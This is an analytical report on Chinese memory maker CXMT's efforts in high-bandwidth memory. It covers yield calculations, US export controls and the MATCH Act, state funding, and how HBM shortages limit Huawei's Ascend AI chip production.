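The leaders have not fully solved stacking either. Wang and colleagues report that twelve-die HBM4 still has problems with cracked dies, overheating and lost yield. SK Hynix was making twelve-die HBM4 in 2026 but still qualifying a sixteen-die version, according to ServeTheHome.

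### How yield falls as stacks get taller

Some experts told Zakaria that CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not exceed 40% until the second half of 2026. Suppose that 40% of its eight-die stacks work and that each layer has the same chance of success, whatever happens to the others. The chance for one layer is the eighth root of 0.40:

0.40^(1/8) ≈ 0.89

Each layer then succeeds about 89% of the time. For a twelve-die stack at the same rate:

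0.89¹² ≈ 0.25

Only a quarter of the taller stacks would work.

The assumption that layers fail independently is doubtful, especially when the maker bonds them all at once. If the oven is too hot or the stack warps, several joints may fail together. Such a fault could ruin a stack whether it has eight dies or twelve, so adding four layers would lower yield less than the assumption implies.

Other faults lower the yield of tall stacks further than the calculation suggests. Patel and colleagues point out that small errors can add up. One slightly tilted die may be acceptable, but several can leave the upper layers too far out of line. The table starts from the same 40% yield for an eight-die stack and shows how different kinds of failure would affect a twelve-die stack.

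| Assumption | Yield of a twelve-die stack |
|---|---|
| Every layer fails independently | 25% |
| Faults in the whole stack ruin 30% of stacks, and the other failures are independent | 30% |
| Every failure comes from a fault in the whole stack | 40% |
| The four extra layers each succeed only 80% of the time | 16% |

The calculation also treats 40% as the yield of stacking alone. A maker can test dies before bonding and discard the bad ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* explains that this is essential because a single unrepairable defect ruins the whole stack. If only 35% of dies worked and CXMT stacked them without testing, about one in 4,400 eight-die stacks would contain no bad die.

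Wang and colleagues estimate a total yield of 25% for CXMT's eight-die HBM3, based on a 35% die yield and a 70% assembly yield. A 70% assembly yield means that each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive assembly, and the total yield would fall only to about 21%.

Better dies would probably help CXMT's HBM production most in the short term. One analysis calls stacking the major obstacle, but its own figures suggest that die yield matters more. Perfect stacking alone would raise CXMT's total yield from 25% to 35%, while doubling the share of good dies to 70% would raise it to 49%. Patel and colleagues also considered the front end, where the dies are made, the bigger yield problem for HBM makers in general. Stacking could still become the main obstacle at twelve dies or more, where faults add up, and a die that passes its test on the wafer can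 still fail in a hot stack.

### Cost per bit

CXMT also spends more than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to make ordinary DRAM. Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates the difference at 20% to 30% per bit and attributes it to CXMT's chips being two to three generations behind. *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (2026), a press article reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office, includes his estimate. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than 30% for DDR5.

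These estimates are broadly consistent with CXMT's output. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's share of the world's DRAM bits at 9% in 2025 and its share of wafer capacity at 11% in one passage and 13% in another. CXMT therefore got 20% to 34% fewer bits from each wafer of capacity than its rivals did on average. If all makers had the same cost per wafer, CXMT's cost per bit would be 25% to 51% higher. The top of that range is probably too high, because some of CXMT's capacity was new and had not yet produced chips for sale.

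A cost difference of this size matters little during a shortage. Suppose the leaders spend $1.00 to make a certain amount of memory and CXMT spends $1.25. At a price of $10, the leaders' gross margin is 90% and CXMT's is 87.5%. At $1.30, the leaders' margin is still 23%, but CXMT's is only 4%. CXMT's actual margins have been even lower. In 2023, it spent $2.13 on making chips for every dollar of sales, and its gross margin was still slightly negative in 2024.

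None of these estimates applies to HBM, where CXMT's low yield makes its disadvantage much larger. CXMT also gives up valuable DDR5 and LPDDR output to make HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that it gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM. Companies improve yield by making a product in volume, but CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM, so its HBM yield improves more slowly.

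### How far can CXMT go without EUV?

In late 2025, when CXMT had reached only HBM2, Zakaria analyzed which generation it could reach if export controls stayed the same. He expects it to manage HBM3 and a slower HBM4, but to struggle from HBM4E on. He argues that CXMT's 1z process is good enough for HBM3 dies and that DUV machines should take it as far as 1β, which is enough for HBM4. Its HBM4 would be slower because of the base die. HBM4E would require both 1γ DRAM and an advanced logic base die, and China has no EUV machines for either. Bonding problems would delay CXMT but not stop it.

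CXMT reached HBM3E sooner than its earlier plans suggested. DIGITIMES had reported that CXMT would not finish developing it until 2027. CXMT probably did not mass-produce HBM3, which Zakaria had expected it to do next.

CXMT's HBM3E does not contradict Zakaria's view of what the company's processes can do. He thought 1z was good enough only up to HBM3, and according to Popa, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3. If CXMT used 1z dies, it exceeded that limit more in name than in speed. If it used 1a dies, it was moving to a newer node without EUV, as Zakaria expected.

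The yield forecast he cited was reasonable, if slightly optimistic. Even in early December, only the higher of the two bank estimates put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 40%. The comparison is not exact, because HBM3E is harder to make than HBM3.

Nothing CXMT did in 2026 tests the HBM4E part of the argument, and Micron's experience can support either side. Micron avoided EUV as long as it could and still adopted it at 1γ, which suggests that DUV had become a bad choice. But it used EUV for only one layer, which CXMT might be able to print with repeated DUV patterning at a lower yield and higher cost. The Chinese government might think the result worth paying for even if Micron would not.

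HBM4E also does not strictly require a 1γ die. Samsung used 1c for HBM4 while Micron used 1β, so CXMT could try to build HBM4E from 1β dies. Those dies would probably use more power and hold fewer bits in the same area than 1γ dies, and CXMT would still need a good base die. Zakaria's limit is more convincing as a forecast that Chinese HBM4E will be uncompetitive than as one that China cannot make it.

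CXMT may not need to follow the standard generations. Wang and colleagues expect it to develop custom HBM with Huawei, which they believe could close the bandwidth gap. A wider connection, for example, can make up for slower pins. A stack with HBM4's 2,048 pins running at HBM3's speed of 6.4 gigabits per second would deliver 1,638 GB per second, about 30% more than the fastest standard HBM3E. Huawei would have to design its processors for that memory and fit twice as many wires between the two, and CXMT would still have to make enough good dies.

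## What have export controls and state money done to the gap?

American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced tools for making memory chips and almost any HBM sold on its own. CXMT was already far behind when the controls took effect, so they are probably not the main reason it was late with HBM. State money mattered most in ordinary DRAM, where it kept CXMT operating through years of losses. Chinese toolmakers also gained customers because of the controls, after years of subsidies had failed to win them.

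### Controls on memory factories

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting sales of American tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For memory, "advanced" meant flash with at least 128 layers or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the pattern. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or make these chips. A year later, BIS added more machines to the controls.

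In December 2024, BIS switched from half-pitch, which a seller cannot easily check, to features that an engineer can measure on a finished die. It tightened the test a month later, and a die now counts as advanced if it meets any one of the conditions in the last row.

| Rule | DRAM that counts as advanced |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | Cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
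| January 2025 | Cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias |

The limit on vias is aimed at HBM. It covers SK Hynix's HBM3, which, at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, would fall outside both density limits even though it is far more useful for AI than the denser DDR4.

Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, writes in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) that CXMT has had no access to American tools since January 2025. YMTC lost access in 2022, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence.

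American rules can also apply to tools made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applies American law to a controlled machine built in, say, Singapore if it contains a chip that an American tool helped make. American tools are so common in chip factories that the bureau tells exporters to treat any chip inside a machine as a warning sign. On paper, the rule covers almost every chipmaking machine built outside China.

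But the rule exempts companies in listed countries that run their own export controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. These two countries are home to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, the foreign toolmakers that matter most to CXMT. Grunewald and Akula explain in AI Frontiers that both governments restrict the best immersion DUV machines but still allow sales of older ones.

### Controls on HBM itself

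The December 2024 rule also restricted HBM as a product. It covers any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. That is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. If a stack covers about 110 square millimetres, the limit works out at 220 GB per second, which is below even the 307 GB per second of HBM2:

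HBM2: 307 ÷ 110 ≈ 2.8

HBM3E: 1,254 ÷ 110 ≈ 11.4

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications to sell HBM to companies headquartered in China under a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). An exception allows companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to ship slower stacks under some conditions. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) gives the limit as a bandwidth density of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. If HBM2 and HBM2E stacks have the same area, that limit would allow HBM2 but not HBM2E.

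The ban does not apply to HBM already mounted in an AI chip. It also came with a month's notice, which Chinese companies used to stockpile.

Restricting tools makes HBM harder for CXMT to produce, but restricting HBM removes CXMT's competitors from its home market. Samsung made 20% of its HBM revenue in China in 2024, according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, and the new rule banned those sales. Chinese chip designers that would have preferred Samsung's memory now have a strong reason to help CXMT improve its own.

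### What CXMT can still buy

CXMT is not on the Entity List. Grunewald and Akula attribute this partly to Japan's lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. BIS reportedly considered adding CXMT in May 2025 but seems to have shelved the idea because of trade talks with Beijing. CXMT and YMTC are both on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military, but that list mainly affects Pentagon purchases.

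The Entity List restricts what suppliers can sell to YMTC, whatever YMTC plans to make. The restrictions on CXMT depend on what a factory produces and which machine is being sold, so foreign suppliers can still sell CXMT much of what it needs for HBM.

| Step in making HBM | What CXMT can buy |
|---|---|
| Printing the DRAM die | No EUV machines or the best immersion DUV machines, but older immersion DUV machines |
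| Etching the die and adding thin films | No American tools, but many Japanese ones |
| Making the vias | No American tools, but some Japanese and Chinese ones |
| Cutting the wafer into dies | Most non-American tools, including those that cut with plasma |
| Bonding the stack | Most non-American tools, including those for hybrid bonding |
| Checking that layers line up | Many non-American tools |

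Grunewald and Akula want the United States and its allies to restrict the plasma cutting, hybrid bonding and alignment tools as well. Hybrid bonding could become important for taller stacks, so a ban now would come before CXMT depends on it. Restricting the other two tools would affect HBM that CXMT is already trying to make.

BIS also tried to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule of 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November as part of trade talks with China. The suspension could help YMTC, which has subsidiaries, but makes no difference to CXMT as long as CXMT is off the list.

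### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would bring Japan and the Netherlands into line with American controls. A House member introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senators introduced their own version the same month.

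The bill would ban sales of certain "chokepoint" machines to anyone in China. It would also apply restrictions like those of the Entity List to every factory that CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, SMIC or Hua Hong runs, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Representative Baumgartner. CXMT would then face much the same limits as YMTC.

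The nationwide ban originally covered immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures and are especially useful for making flash. An amendment removed the etchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. YMTC gains little from that change because the bill's second part would still restrict sales to all its factories.

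The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt comparable rules. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) explains that if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' machines. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a future president could not undo the controls alone, because they would be part of a statute.

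The limits on servicing could hurt CXMT sooner than the limits on sales, because the machines it has stockpiled still need spare parts and skilled maintenance. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators have softened the bill's ban on servicing, so companies such as ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect of this change depends on how many licences the Commerce Department would grant.

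The bill was not yet law in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year.

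The Dutch government has been trying to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). They object to the United States deciding what European companies may export. They also have money at stake, since China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). If China's share were still a fifth by then, that loss would equal about half of ASML's Chinese revenue.

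### Licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants

American export controls apply to factories in China whoever owns them, so Samsung and SK Hynix need permission to send American tools to their own plants there. From October 2023, both companies had validated end-user status, which spared them from applying for each shipment. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw that status at the end of the year and would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades. It then approved shipments for 2026 under annual licences.

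These licences have little direct effect on the gap in HBM, since both companies make their HBM in South Korea, but they matter for ordinary DRAM and flash. SK Hynix cannot install EUV machines in its DRAM plant in Wuxi, so the plant will gradually fall behind. If the United States stopped renewing the licences, the Korean companies would lose output during a severe shortage, and the gap with China would narrow.

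### State money and CXMT's listing

The estimate that China has spent $150 billion of public money on chips covers the whole industry, including makers of logic chips, tools and materials. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* traces the effort to 2014 and 2015. The goal was for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

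The best-known source of state money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), though Triolo reports that the fund has been slow to spend the money after earlier corruption scandals. In late 2025 the government launched a venture capital fund that could eventually mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other technologies, with investments lasting 15 to 20 years.

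In the third quarter of 2026, during the shortage, Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together made about $143 billion in operating profit. That is nearly as much as China is estimated to have spent on its entire chip industry in a decade. China cannot expect to outspend them for long while prices stay this high.

State money was more valuable to CXMT when prices were low. In 2017, the city of Hefei agreed to raise about four-fifths of an 18-billion-yuan budget for the company's first project, with the chip designer GigaDevice raising the rest. As late as 2023, CXMT's chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for. Few private investors would have kept paying for new factories at such a loss. Without patient public owners, CXMT would probably have been much smaller when the shortage began, and might not have survived to benefit from it.

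The state still owned a large part of CXMT before its listing. According to its prospectus, a Hefei state-owned company held about 12%, the second phase of the Big Fund about 9% and an Anhui provincial investment company about 8%. No shareholder had control.

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. They rose more than 500% on the first day, and by the end of the week the company was worth 3.54 trillion yuan ($523 billion), more than any other Chinese company, according to the article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted. Most of that paper gain went to existing shareholders, including the state investors, because the newly issued shares were only a small part of the company.

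The prospectus allocated 7.5 billion yuan of the planned proceeds to upgrading production lines, 13 billion to improving DRAM technology and 9 billion to longer-term research. The total of 29.5 billion yuan is less than the 54 billion yuan CXMT earned in net profit in the third quarter alone. By late 2026, the company could pay for much of its own expansion, and a lack of money no longer held back its HBM.

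### Secrets from South Korea

South Korean prosecutors say that CXMT, which had bought Qimonda's patents and documents, also received secrets stolen from Samsung.

In February 2025, a Seoul court convicted a former Samsung manager of leaking the company's 18-nanometre DRAM technology to CXMT and sentenced him to seven years in prison, but it did not convict CXMT.

In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung executives and engineers, over technology for a newer generation of DRAM. Prosecutors allege that one employee copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving for CXMT, and that CXMT used the information to develop its own process. A trial could show that the information was less complete or less useful than they believe.

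If the charges are true, the leaks could help explain why CXMT caught up faster in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. A list of process steps can save years of experiments on a DRAM die, but a company could not learn from it how to bond twelve dies without cracking or overheating them. Samsung had no easy answer to that problem either, since it was struggling with HBM itself.

### Did the controls slow CXMT's HBM?

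David Feith, who defended the controls to a Senate committee in June 2026, argues that they work when they target real bottlenecks. His best example is EUV, which no Chinese company uses to make chips in volume. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he also cites Chinese complaints about chip shortages and the effort smugglers go to as signs that the controls are having an effect.

These are good signs that China wants what it cannot buy. But to show that controls widened the gap in memory production, Feith would need evidence that CXMT would have made good HBM sooner without the controls, and that evidence is harder to find.

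CXMT was already behind in HBM before the December 2024 controls. It had started mass-producing HBM2 earlier that year, eight years after Samsung. Wang wrote that December that underinvestment had set China back in HBM more than export controls had. The market had looked too small to be worth the effort, and even Samsung had dissolved its HBM team in 2019. A lack of EUV lithography also does not explain CXMT's problems with HBM3 and HBM3E, since Micron made the DRAM for HBM3E without EUV.

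Forecasts from before and around the time of the rule give conflicting answers about its effect:

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, January 2024 | CXMT could ship HBM3E by mid-2025 | It began limited production in November 2026 |
| Wang, December 2024 | CXMT could match the HBM then on the market in six to eight years, or later because of the controls | It began making HBM3E after two years, though at a low yield and with performance closer to HBM3 |

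SemiAnalysis made its forecast before the December rule, so the controls could have caused the long delay that followed. Wang made his after the rule, and CXMT moved faster than he expected. More likely, both forecasts were inaccurate about what CXMT could do, and neither is strong evidence of the controls' effect.

The controls could also have slowed CXMT by preventing American engineers from helping it. Toolmakers send engineers to help customers install and adjust machines, which is why SK Hynix had trouble when Hanmi withdrew its service teams. Memory makers gain some of their experience from this help, and CXMT's main problem was lack of experience. The controls may therefore have caused some of its low yield, even though it had enough machines.

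The controls probably delayed CXMT in HBM, perhaps by a year or so, but most of its lag would have existed without them. Their effect should grow at HBM4E, where the lack of EUV matters much more.

### Did they build up China's toolmakers?

By contrast, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, think the main effect of the controls has been to make China more self-reliant. Triolo goes further and says the strategy of targeting bottlenecks has failed.

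Their strongest evidence is the timing of Chinese toolmakers' growth. Before the controls tightened, these companies had about 10% to 15% of their home market, despite government support since 2014. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Chinese chipmakers had been reluctant to risk their yields on inferior tools, but the controls made foreign suppliers seem risky too. Triolo expects that by 2028 half the tools in every new Chinese factory could be Chinese-made, which he thinks would have been inconceivable in 2022.

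Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance in chips anyway. The critics have the better argument here. The government already had that ambition, but this does not explain why Chinese toolmakers sold so little for years and then doubled or tripled their share after the controls. A factory owner can put up with a slightly worse solar panel, but a faulty chipmaking machine can ruin every wafer that passes through it.

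Chinese toolmakers have not shown that their new tools can replace foreign ones in advanced memory. Chinese companies supply 40% of the country's etching and thin-film tools overall, but no more than about 15% of the advanced ones, by Zakaria's figures. The CSIS paper suggests that much of the growth came from factories making older chips. A Chinese company has reportedly begun making an immersion DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV prototype with parts from old ASML machines. Neither report shows that the machines can print millions of good dies.

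Some of the other evidence against the controls is weak. The CSIS paper links a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but the first ones came in October, when less than three months of the year remained. Triolo's claim that the strategy has failed also fits badly with his own account of CXMT. He expected its 2026 output to be mainly HBM2 and HBM2E, with a little early HBM3, which would have left it well behind the leaders.

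Foreign toolmakers have clearly lost business. American companies told CSIS that their sales in China would be growing much faster if Chinese customers were not replacing their machines. Japanese and Dutch companies took part of this business because they could still sell some of what American companies could not. Feith sees that as a reason to make allies adopt the same rules, but doing so could equally give Chinese toolmakers the customers that Tokyo Electron and ASML would lose. Memory makers have lost less from the HBM ban because other customers were eager to buy everything they could produce.

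### What CXMT's growth says about wider controls

CXMT kept expanding after it lost access to American tools. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that its capacity will grow by almost a third during 2026. Feith and Triolo can both use this expansion to support their case, Feith by crediting Japanese and Dutch tool sales and Triolo by crediting Chinese tools.

A list of the machines in CXMT's newest production lines would largely settle whether wider export controls could still work. If most are Japanese, Dutch or from CXMT's stockpile, wider controls could stop its growth once the stockpile runs out. If a large share are Chinese and work nearly as well, wider controls would come too late and mostly hurt foreign suppliers. One analysis that Grunewald and Akula cited found that CXMT had enough equipment for HBM until 2026 or 2027, so its expansion so far is consistent with a large stockpile.

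Even if the MATCH Act worked as intended, it would probably limit CXMT's ordinary DRAM before its HBM, which was expected to take up less than a tenth of the company's capacity at the end of 2026. If CXMT could not buy more machines or get enough spare parts, it could move equipment from DDR5 and LPDDR to HBM, though it would lose profitable sales. The Chinese government might well insist on the switch because Chinese AI companies badly need HBM. The rest of the world would then have less ordinary DRAM during a shortage, while CXMT's HBM production could keep growing.

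## How does the gap limit Chinese AI chips?

Memory limited China's output of AI chips in 2026 more than logic did. Huawei could probably have obtained enough logic dies for several times as many chips as it made, but Chinese factories produced enough HBM for only about a sixth of the chips it did make. Huawei supplied the rest with slower memory and with foreign HBM, some of which was smuggled. The evidence that the shortage held back Chinese AI models is much weaker.

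### Logic dies and HBM

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei was getting logic dies faster than it could get HBM for them. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls, and SMIC was adding capacity in China. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but could make 1.175 million if it had enough HBM for every die. For 2026, it estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million chips with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with the HBM that CXMT could produce.

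SemiAnalysis also expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and doubted that the company could make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more. Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips. Half of those don't use HBM, which SemiAnalysis had considered necessary for serious AI work. The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected.

A rough calculation suggests that SemiAnalysis was right about logic. Each Ascend 950 contains two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, and each older 910C contains two of about 665. A wafer holds roughly 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones. If only a quarter of the dies work and packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, Huawei needs about 130,000 wafers for its 1.5 million chips, or 11,000 a month. SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC could start 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.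 The true margin is smaller because SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors, and because the 950 needs SMIC's newest process, which is probably only part of that capacity.

Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the supply of memory, so its estimate alone cannot prove that memory was the limit. But its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips.

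The actions of Huawei and the Chinese government are better evidence. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but not to allow lithography tools or more access to TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, November 2026) describes a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. Huawei presumably asked because it has logic dies but not enough memory to go with them.

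Chip prices also suggest that HBM is scarce, though less clearly. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, and that Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any increase, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, but the price of the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, also rose by about a third during the year. All DRAM became much more expensive in 2026, so the price rises are evidence of a general memory shortage as well as a shortage of HBM.

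### Where Huawei's memory came from

Epoch AI assigns each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The first three columns below are its estimates, and the last two are calculated using its figures for each chip's speed. A 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and Epoch AI's total implies that a 910C has about 0.8 times the speed of an H100.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth (petabytes per second) |
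|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1,200 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1,380 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 960 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 320 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3,860 |

Foreign HBM went into about a third of the chips but accounts for 44% of the bandwidth. Chinese HBM accounts for a quarter.

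The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought as much HBM as they could before the American ban took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates it at about 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Samsung was struggling to sell HBM to Western chip designers at the time, so it had plenty to spare.

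Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used stacks from it in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. That comes to 6.1 million stacks in working chips, or 7.6 million including those ruined in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses. HBM smuggled in 2025 was used in place of some stockpiled stacks, which left enough for another 150,000 910Cs and brings the total to 430,000.

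This remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumptions. Huawei could make 130,000 fewer 910Cs in 2026 if it received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, and 130,000 more if it received 90%.

The smuggling figures are even less certain, and Epoch AI calls them "highly uncertain and speculative". It looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors alleged to have sold restricted HBM to China. It treated revenue above their usual level as smuggling, converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumed Huawei received 80%. The estimate would be too low if other companies also smuggled HBM, and too high if some of the extra revenue came from legitimate sales. SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that this channel had closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

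The estimate of 80,000 chips also depends on the assumed price of memory. Epoch AI assumed $15 per gigabyte, at which a 24 GB stack costs $360. That fits the account of a Shenzhen broker quoted in Stan's article, who said that a unit of HBM3E had sold for several hundred dollars a year earlier. By November 2026 the price was about $4,000. The distributors may have received much less than the final buyer paid, but if they charged three times the assumed price, the same revenue would represent enough memory for only 27,000 chips. The Information could not establish the full extent of the smuggling, and TechRadar pointed out that The Information's report gave no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

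Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. Those chips would need 960,000 working stacks, but CXMT probably did not mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and began making HBM3E commercially only in November. Without those chips, Huawei would have made 1.26 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 760,000 H100s, and depended more on foreign HBM than Epoch AI estimated.

### Computing power and bandwidth

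Huawei produces 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, 3.8% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. Epoch AI thinks the figure could be as high as 6%. Without any Chinese HBM, it would be 3.3%. If smuggling in 2026 were five times what Epoch AI assumes, the figure would rise only to about 4.5%.

More memory would help Huawei a lot, but would still leave it far behind Nvidia. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM. Those would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's weaker processors would account for much of the remaining gap.

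The gap between Nvidia's B300 and the 950DT is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. The B300 has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic speed in a compact number format, but only twice the bandwidth. Nvidia's manufacturing advantage matters more for arithmetic than for memory, because arithmetic benefits directly from denser transistors.

Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that the gap is nearly 200 times in computing power and 71 times in bandwidth. The gap in computing power is larger because Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM.

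Counting all of Huawei's memory sources narrows both gaps. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 chips have a total memory bandwidth of about 68,000 petabytes per second. Huawei's total is 3,860, or 5.7% of that, which is a gap of about 18 times, compared with 26 times in computing power. The bandwidth gap may matter more to a company serving a chatbot, and the computing gap to one training a new model. Both comparisons use peak speeds, which probably understates Nvidia's lead because its more mature software keeps its chips busier.

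### The 950PR and the 950DT

The two Ascend 950 models have the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of its predecessor, the 910C. The 950DT, meant for decode and training, has 4 terabytes per second.

The production schedule suggests that memory supply shaped this design. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for late in the year, when more HBM might be available.

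Dividing the work this way makes sense even for companies with plenty of memory. When a user sends a prompt, a 950PR can process it and pass the resulting key-value cache to a 950DT, which writes the answer. This works well only if the ratio of the two chips suits the workload. Suppose a model reads 100 GB of weights for each token, and users send prompts of 2,000 tokens and receive answers of 5,000. A 950PR needs 0.4 seconds of arithmetic for each prompt, so it can process 2.5 prompts per second. A 950DT serving 50 users at once can write at most 2,000 tokens, or 0.4 answers, per second. Each 950PR could therefore supply about six 950DTs, and more if the users' caches slow down the decoding, but Huawei is making more than two 950PRs for every 950DT.

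The ratio is better if 910Cs also do decode, or if answers are short. At 500 tokens per answer, one 950DT could generate answers to the prompts processed by more than one 950PR. But reasoning models and AI agents often produce long outputs, so Huawei's HBM shortage would be most noticeable in the products AI companies most want to sell.

A 950PR can also do decode, but slowly. At the prices Reuters reported, it offers slightly more bandwidth for the money than the 950DT, with 20 GB per second for every 1,000 yuan compared with 16. It can compete on this measure despite its inferior memory, which shows how expensive HBM had become in China. A customer could spread a model over several 950PRs to add up their bandwidth, but this would require more power, more networking and more time passing data between chips.

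The higher prices also weaken one of Huawei's selling points, bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which made the two chips equal on that measure. At $37,255, the 950DT offers little more than half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

### Huawei's own-brand HBM

Huawei says both models use its own HBM, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. It has not said where or how the memory is made.

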